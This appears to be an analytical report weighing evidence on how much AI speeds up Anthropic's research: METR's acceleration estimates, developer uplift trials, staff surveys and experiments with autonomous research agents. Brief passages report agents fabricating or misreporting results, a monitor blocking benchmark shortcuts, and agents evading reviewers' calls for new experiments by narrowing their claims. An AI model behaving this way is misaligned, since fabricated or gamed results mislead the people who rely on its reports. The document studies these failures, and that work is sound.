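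The estimate includes models that Anthropic has kept for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

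The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. The internal models matter more because they help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it. Suppose the underlying trend had stayed at 15 points a year and Mythos Preview had added 14 points at once. Scores would have risen 29 points in the year of the jump, about as much as if the rate of progress had doubled. The next year, they would have risen by only 15.

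Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a one-time jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. But the internal models came after Mythos Preview, and their scores kept rising faster than the old trend, which a jump alone doesn't explain.

dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a smaller jump, at Mythos Preview, followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier growth rate. This was an informal exercise, but the objection is sound, because fitting a straight line through the whole year counts part of any one-off gain as a faster trend.

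The internal models may also be fewer independent observations than they seem. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the graph as two public models, and dprkay suspects that the models in each pair share a pre-trained network. The internal versions scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public ones, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, much of the evidence that growth stayed fast after Mythos Preview comes from very few training runs.

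METR's result also changes with the choice of data and method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate, with internal models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 times |
| METR's range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit, after a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 times |
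| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would be no surprise) |

Every figure is above 1, so some acceleration on this index seems likely. The evidence that the pace has doubled is much weaker.

The 1.4 is the hardest figure to reconcile with METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's early models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its series could be the better guide to real ability. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

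### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts covered a detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR that Anthropic considered too sensitive.

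Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He shared many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

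McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical methods but less convincing for simple totals, such as how much faster experiment compute or staff numbers grew after October 2025. Those totals would help outsiders judge what caused the acceleration without revealing how to reproduce it, though competitors would no doubt want them too.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The redacted evidence is therefore a reason for outsiders to give METR's opinion some weight, but not to assume that all of it supports a larger number.

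### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

METR gives three reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. The first is that it may give too little weight to causes other than AI. That would affect the explanation of the speed-up more than its size, but if those causes are temporary, the present pace would also be a poor guide to the next year.

Second, AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which also suit RL best. Scores on such tasks can overstate how useful an AI's work is. In a March 2026 note, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. A company could therefore double its progress on the tests while its progress on usable code rose much less.

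The third reason is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. If the normal rate was 20 points a year rather than 15, the recent rate of 29 would be 1.45 times the normal rate, almost the same as the result for all developers together.

METR also gives three reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, so an average over the whole year would understate the pace in October. Anthropic is still automating more of its research, which could speed up progress further. And AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effect has.

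Model 2 may be an example of this last problem. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the model only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored much higher than Mythos Preview's 54.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal use without giving it many general skills, so a general index would understate its value to the company.

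### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps about 80 per cent. That figure is a share of the increase over the earlier rate, not of Anthropic's total progress.

Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without the additional AI help, progress would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80 per cent share, AI has made progress about 1.2 times as fast if the total acceleration is 1.3 times, and about 2.1 times as fast if the total is 3 times. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain even if the 80 per cent share is correct, because the size of the total acceleration is uncertain.

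AI's share of the acceleration is hard to check. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, and its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though it regards the informal staff polls as very weak evidence. It also reports that Anthropic uses AI extensively and that AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over time. But many other things at the company grew during the same year. No one can observe what Anthropic would have done over the same 12 months without its AI tools, and the public version doesn't contain enough data to estimate it.

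The start of the acceleration is especially hard to attribute to AI. A model can speed up research only after staff begin to use it, and the benefit appears in AECI only when the next models finish training. dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long. The models Anthropic released in late 2025 would therefore have benefited mainly from the weaker tools of earlier that year. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part at that stage. By autumn 2026, AI is a more plausible cause, because staff had been using much stronger models for months.

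Several other causes could produce at least some of the same pattern:

- **Larger models.** If Mythos Preview was in a larger class than the Opus models, part of the gain came from a one-off increase in size. The later internal models suggest that this wasn't the whole cause.
- **RL.** Anthropic may have expanded its RL from a small base, as the industry did from 2024. This would raise scores fastest on the checkable tasks that AECI contains.
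- **Catching up.** A company that is behind can copy methods that rivals have already proved. If Anthropic was behind in 2024 and 2025, some of its later growth would not be available to a company already in the lead.
- **More staff and experiments.** Extra people and chips could have produced more improvements even if AI had contributed nothing new.

These causes also interact with AI. For example, an agent that writes training tasks makes it easier to expand RL, and the resulting gain is due partly to the agent and partly to the additional RL. The percentage credited to each therefore depends on which contribution one removes first.

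Based on METR's assessment, AI was more likely than not an important cause of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. The 80 per cent figure deserves much less confidence, and METR did not test whether the loop meets the 15 per cent condition for sustaining itself. McCandlish notes that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. It mostly assists human researchers. METR did not see evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that.

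### What public data show

Data from other companies provide a useful check, because their researchers also have powerful coding agents. If these tools had doubled the pace of research everywhere, the best public ECI scores should have started rising faster in 2026. They had not by September, when Epoch estimated that they had risen by 14 points a year over the previous two years, close to the 15 points a year it had found after the 2024 break in the trend.

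This counts against a recent doubling across the industry, but it doesn't refute METR's result for Anthropic. The public record leaves out unreleased models. It also tracks whichever company leads, so a company that starts behind can improve very quickly without changing the trend until it takes the lead. AECI and the ECI may also contain different tests. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration appears only when internal models are included. If so, outsiders will tend to notice a real acceleration late, and until then they can't easily tell it from a company's misleading claim.

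Data on real work also suggest less dramatic progress. Naam found that OpenAI's internal data lagged behind METR's trend. He argues that tests a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks over the messy work that people do. Both findings can be correct, since METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks at a different company.

Revenue growth has clearly sped up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But combined growth could speed up without any one company growing faster, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. For example, if one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year,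 while another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd recognises this, and asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. A new algorithm or a newly found software flaw is closer to the output of research than a benchmark score is. But counts of discoveries rise when more people search, and they can fall when the easy discoveries run out, whether or not AI helps. They are also weak evidence of how quickly a laboratory improves its next model, because most laboratories keep their best training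 methods secret. Records that end in August 2026 are also too early to show the effect of the internal models in METR's assessment.

### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI abilities. The policy includes a threshold for AI that fits two years of progress into one year. This threshold is an early warning, and AI could reach it long before automating all research.

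In May, before it began its work inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report that covered this kind of risk and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had used a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

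Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

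In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that the company had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy.

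Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. METR's figure of 1.9 covers all causes of faster progress, while Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI had sped up its research. If the total is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could then have made about two years of progress in one year without AI having doubled the pace.

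In a November filing, Anthropic treated the threshold as met on the basis of models it expected to have in future, which makes its earlier statements out of date. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical document that accompanies the model, Anthropic concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because a company can start applying its precautions before a model that needs them exists. The filing is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects its next models to do, and weaker evidence that AI had already doubled the pace of its research.

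## How much AI tools speed up the people who build AI

Measuring the people who use AI tools is a more direct way to estimate the tools' effect than looking at benchmark trends, which can't separate AI's help from everything else that changed at a company in the same year. Uplift is the amount a person or organisation gets done with AI help divided by the amount they get done without it. Published figures for people who write software range from below 1, meaning AI slowed them down, to about 13. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things, such as coding speed, the amount of code written and research speed.

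### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the time writing code and the rest reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 4 hours of coding and 60 hours of everything else, so the whole job goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only about 1.7 times faster.

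Results also depend on experiments, which need chips. Kwa (2026), in a METR note, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If the researcher has the same chips as before, a tenfold speed-up in coding, which speeds up labour 1.6 times, makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. The exponents are only Greenblatt's estimates, but any labour exponent below 1 would make the research speed-up smaller than the labour speed-up.

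The example could understate the speedup, since AI may also help with reading and planning. Researchers can also change how they work, for instance by coding and testing five versions of an idea instead of spending a day choosing one.

Many reported gains are too large because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand, and the time such a job would have taken is a poor measure of its value. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had not assigned an engineer to spend four years on the job, so it presumably valued the result at less than that much of an engineer's time. Tom Cunningham calls such work "Cadillac tasks".

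### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran the best-designed test, a randomised trial published in July 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The trial used tools from February to June 2025, so it is poor evidence of what current agents can do, but it is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Kwa attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, which would be less of a problem at an AI company.

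METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
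| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18 per cent cut in time is an uplift of about 1.2. Both newer intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI, a problem that more data would not fix. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

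Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, or by 26 per cent. If the developer keeps those last two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a fall from 80 hours to 72, or 10 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of the people reluctant to work without AI. Some participants didn't finish the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

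The refusals are some evidence that the tools had improved. But the developers in the first trial also thought they were benefiting, so developers' strong preference for AI doesn't show that it speeds them up much. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second design would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

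### Estimates from memory and from transcripts

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and researchers can use them to ask directly about the value of work. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. After looking at some respondents' public work, METR thought the highest estimates were probably exaggerated.

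The survey's figure for March 2025 can be compared with METR's first trial, which was running at the time. Developers in that trial were slower with AI. The survey covered different people, and its questions were about value instead of time, so both results could be right. Still, respondents remembered a 30 per cent gain from a period when a careful trial found a loss, which is a reason to discount the later figure of 2.

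METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven METR staff working with Claude Code in January 2026, to avoid relying on memory. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. AI appeared to make the assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster.

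METR describes this method as a way to find an upper bound. The records cover only work that people chose to give to an agent, including tasks they might otherwise have skipped. If the assisted tasks had made up a fifth of a person's old workload and now went 13 times faster, the whole job would go only 1.2 times faster.

### Anthropic's code

Anthropic has published more figures on its own staff than other laboratories have, and the best known are about code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

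The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. An 80 per cent share could mean that engineers write as much by hand as before and the total is five times as large, or that the total is unchanged and engineers have handed over most of the typing. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader objected that the quality of committed code would have to have fallen a long way for this to be true, and that engineers at good companies are responsible for what they submit. But code can be low-value because its purpose hardly matters, even if it is well written.

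Anthropic's second figure does measure quantity: its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though elsewhere in the same article the comparison is with 2021–2025. The company counts everyone who has contributed code in the past 12 months. It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but still thinks the figure overstates the real gain.

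The two figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of eight times as much code, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times as much as engineers used to write in total, and engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before. Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to its system missing some of Claude's code and to the remainder including code generated automatically by other software. Claude's true share is therefore probably above 80 per cent, which makes the share even less useful for tracking further gains.

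Code output has also risen sharply across the software industry. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about a billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. It is hard to believe that the amount of useful software being produced has also grown 14-fold.

### What eight times as much code could mean

Kwa tries to work out how much more research each person does from the eightfold rise in code. The argument relies on four assumptions:

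1. Researchers spent half their time on code before AI.
2. AI doesn't speed up the other half of their work.
3. The new code is equivalent to the old code, line for line.
4. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

In the simplest version, research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work therefore multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

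This is much higher than the 1.6 in the earlier example because the two calculations treat extra code differently. The example assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. On that assumption, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their projects, and therefore their code, even if coding became instant. An eightfold rise would be impossible. So either extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher tests more ideas instead of thinking longer about each, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old code.

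Nobody knows how easily code can replace other work in AI research. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily stand in for another. Kwa finds that the answer hardly depends on it:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
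| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers shift time away from coding. They could still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. In the last row, extra code is nearly as good as other work, so researchers spend almost all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code.

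The result is nearly constant partly by luck. If code output rises by a factor M, the effect of a small change in the elasticity is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

The first assumption matters more. Kwa set the coding share at half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. In the simplest version, a share of 40 per cent gives an uplift of 2.3, and a share below a third gives less than 2.

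The third assumption is the weakest. AI may speed up the writing of unimportant code more than code for a large and expensive experiment. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, completed changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

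Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

Code that does something new but nearly useless is harder to rule out. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers might also spend more time coding because it has become fun, which would violate the fourth assumption.

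Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Still, the calculation shows that an uplift above 2 is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 per researcher makes research only 1.8 times as fast when compute is fixed, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5.

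### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

The weakest evidence comes from asking staff how productive they feel. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. With so few people, one answer changes the result by six percentage points, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

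METR also criticised how the survey framed its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. It recommended a better survey and other evidence that could give earlier warning. METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk of automating research, but mainly because of METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had done so.

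Anthropic staff estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 1.3 and 8 times as productive individually, with a median of 2. On Patel's podcast that February, Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent. Doubling individual productivity would give a total speed-up of about 45 per cent by Greenblatt's formula, so limits on chips alone don't explain the difference. Either staff were overestimating their gains, or delays elsewhere in the company were offsetting them.

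The fourfold figure comes from a larger poll in March 2026. Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. But respondents still had to imagine working without tools they used every day. Anthropic says many may not have thought carefully about this, and expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

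Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the claim would mean Anthropic's current AI tools help it as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without them. An employee who finishes typical coding tasks four times faster could sincerely answer "4" without making that stronger claim.

By October 2026, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated their uplift at around 12 on average, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports 12 as the upper end rather than the average. The number came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR gave the polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

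Taken literally, a 12-fold uplift on the same mix of work means doing what used to take eight hours in 40 minutes. Anyone who used to spend more than 40 minutes a day in meetings or thinking about results would have to do those things faster too. The figure is more plausible as an estimate for the tasks people give to Claude.

A twelvefold gain in labour is also hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed from all causes. By Greenblatt's formula, such a gain would make research nearly four times as fast without any extra chips. METR's figures imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which by the same formula means an uplift of about 2.6 per researcher. That is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, but it supports that estimate only modestly, because the formula's exponents are rough and the two estimates are not fully independent.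 Mowshowitz reports that METR's evidence included Anthropic's code counts and staff surveys.

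## What AI agents can and cannot do in research on their own

Uplift figures describe people working with AI, so they don't measure how far an agent would get without human direction. A research project involves choosing a question, designing a test that could answer it, doing the engineering, running the experiments, judging the results and deciding what to do next. Agents are now good at much of the engineering and at running experiments. There is less evidence on the other steps, and it suggests that agents are particularly bad at recognising when an approach has failed and starting again.

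### Tasks with a score

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a piece of chip-level code run faster. METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. When agents and experts each had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high. But with eight hours the experts narrowly beat the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helps a lot over two hours but less once the easy improvements have run out.

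Those agents are now two years old, and newer ones have since overtaken people on at least one task of this kind. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small model. It reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

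The speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training runs. Comparing models with each other, or with the human, is more informative than the speedup itself because they all get the same task.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, they put in 80 hours between them, about a tenth of the agents' time. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale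 models.

Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project because the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a verifiable task because a computer could score the result. Both descriptions are fair, but a reliable score removes much of the difficulty of research. An agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever scores best, with little ability to judge beforehand which ones are promising.

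### Searching for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger search of this kind and compared it with human ideas. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, the procedure was:

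1. Four agents survey the existing research.
2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each picks a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and blocks shortcuts such as training on the benchmark's own data.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. Each agent then starts again, for up to 48 hours.

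On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing one symptom and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

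For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Both results are good evidence that the agents had found real improvements. However, when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. The success therefore depended partly on people choosing a varied set of benchmarks when they designed the test.

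For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers could not test an idea and revise it, as they normally would. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per fault, while the researchers proposed about four. The highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. In that arrangement, people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. Cost is a strong argument for it, because an agent cost about $4 an hour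 and a researcher $150.

The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not help, which is some evidence that agents can choose a starting point as well as an experienced researcher, at least on well-studied faults. But all the agents first read the same survey of human research, so the runs that didn't start from a human idea still drew on many human ideas.

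### Two unpublished papers

Agents are harder to test on questions that have no automatic score. One approach is to submit AI-written papers to conferences. An AI system from the company Sakana wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the bar for acceptance. But developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

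In what they call a shadow evaluation, researchers gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. People who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's result as if for a conference.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, chips for experiments and full web access.

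The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agent's later work was flawed. On the personas paper, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. On the other paper, the agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours after small tests.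 With more than 100 hours left, it gave up on building a detector and wrote a paper arguing that none could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work far more slowly. Stopping early looks easier to fix than poor judgement, for instance with software that prevents it.

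They tried something similar when they repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. A loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money left. The agent went through its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on moving between hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset, which was a clear improvement on the earlier agent's mostly artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

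Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the researchers have published the reviews, and the papers' defects are plain enough that bias probably didn't decide the verdict. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text.

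The choice of models limits the result more. The experiment left out Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted what it could do in advanced AI research. The finding therefore applies to good public models from mid-2026, which may be well behind those laboratories use internally. It is also unclear how much of a laboratory's progress comes from questions as open as these. If most of it comes from improving known scores, the agents in Chen's study are a better guide to what agents can contribute.

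### Judging results

Each agent could send its paper for criticism to a separate agent that saw only the finished document, and to outside reviewing tools. The separate agent never accepted a paper in about 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later named, including the hand-picked examples.

But the agents made poor use of these reviews. When the criticism called for a new experiment, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient tool's recommendation to accept. They were better at checking details. A helper agent made up or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

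Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, laboratories could use the reviewers' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and improve quickly. Their experiment can't establish whether reviewers can do this, because both papers in it were bad. The test would need good papers too, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these two.

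*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a failure in which research looks convincing to both people and agents but contains an error that neither notices. This is most likely where nobody has a dependable way to check the work. It is more serious than a bad paper, which wastes a laboratory's time, because an undetected error could lead the laboratory to train its next model with a harmful method, and later research would then build on the mistake.

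### What Anthropic's index measures

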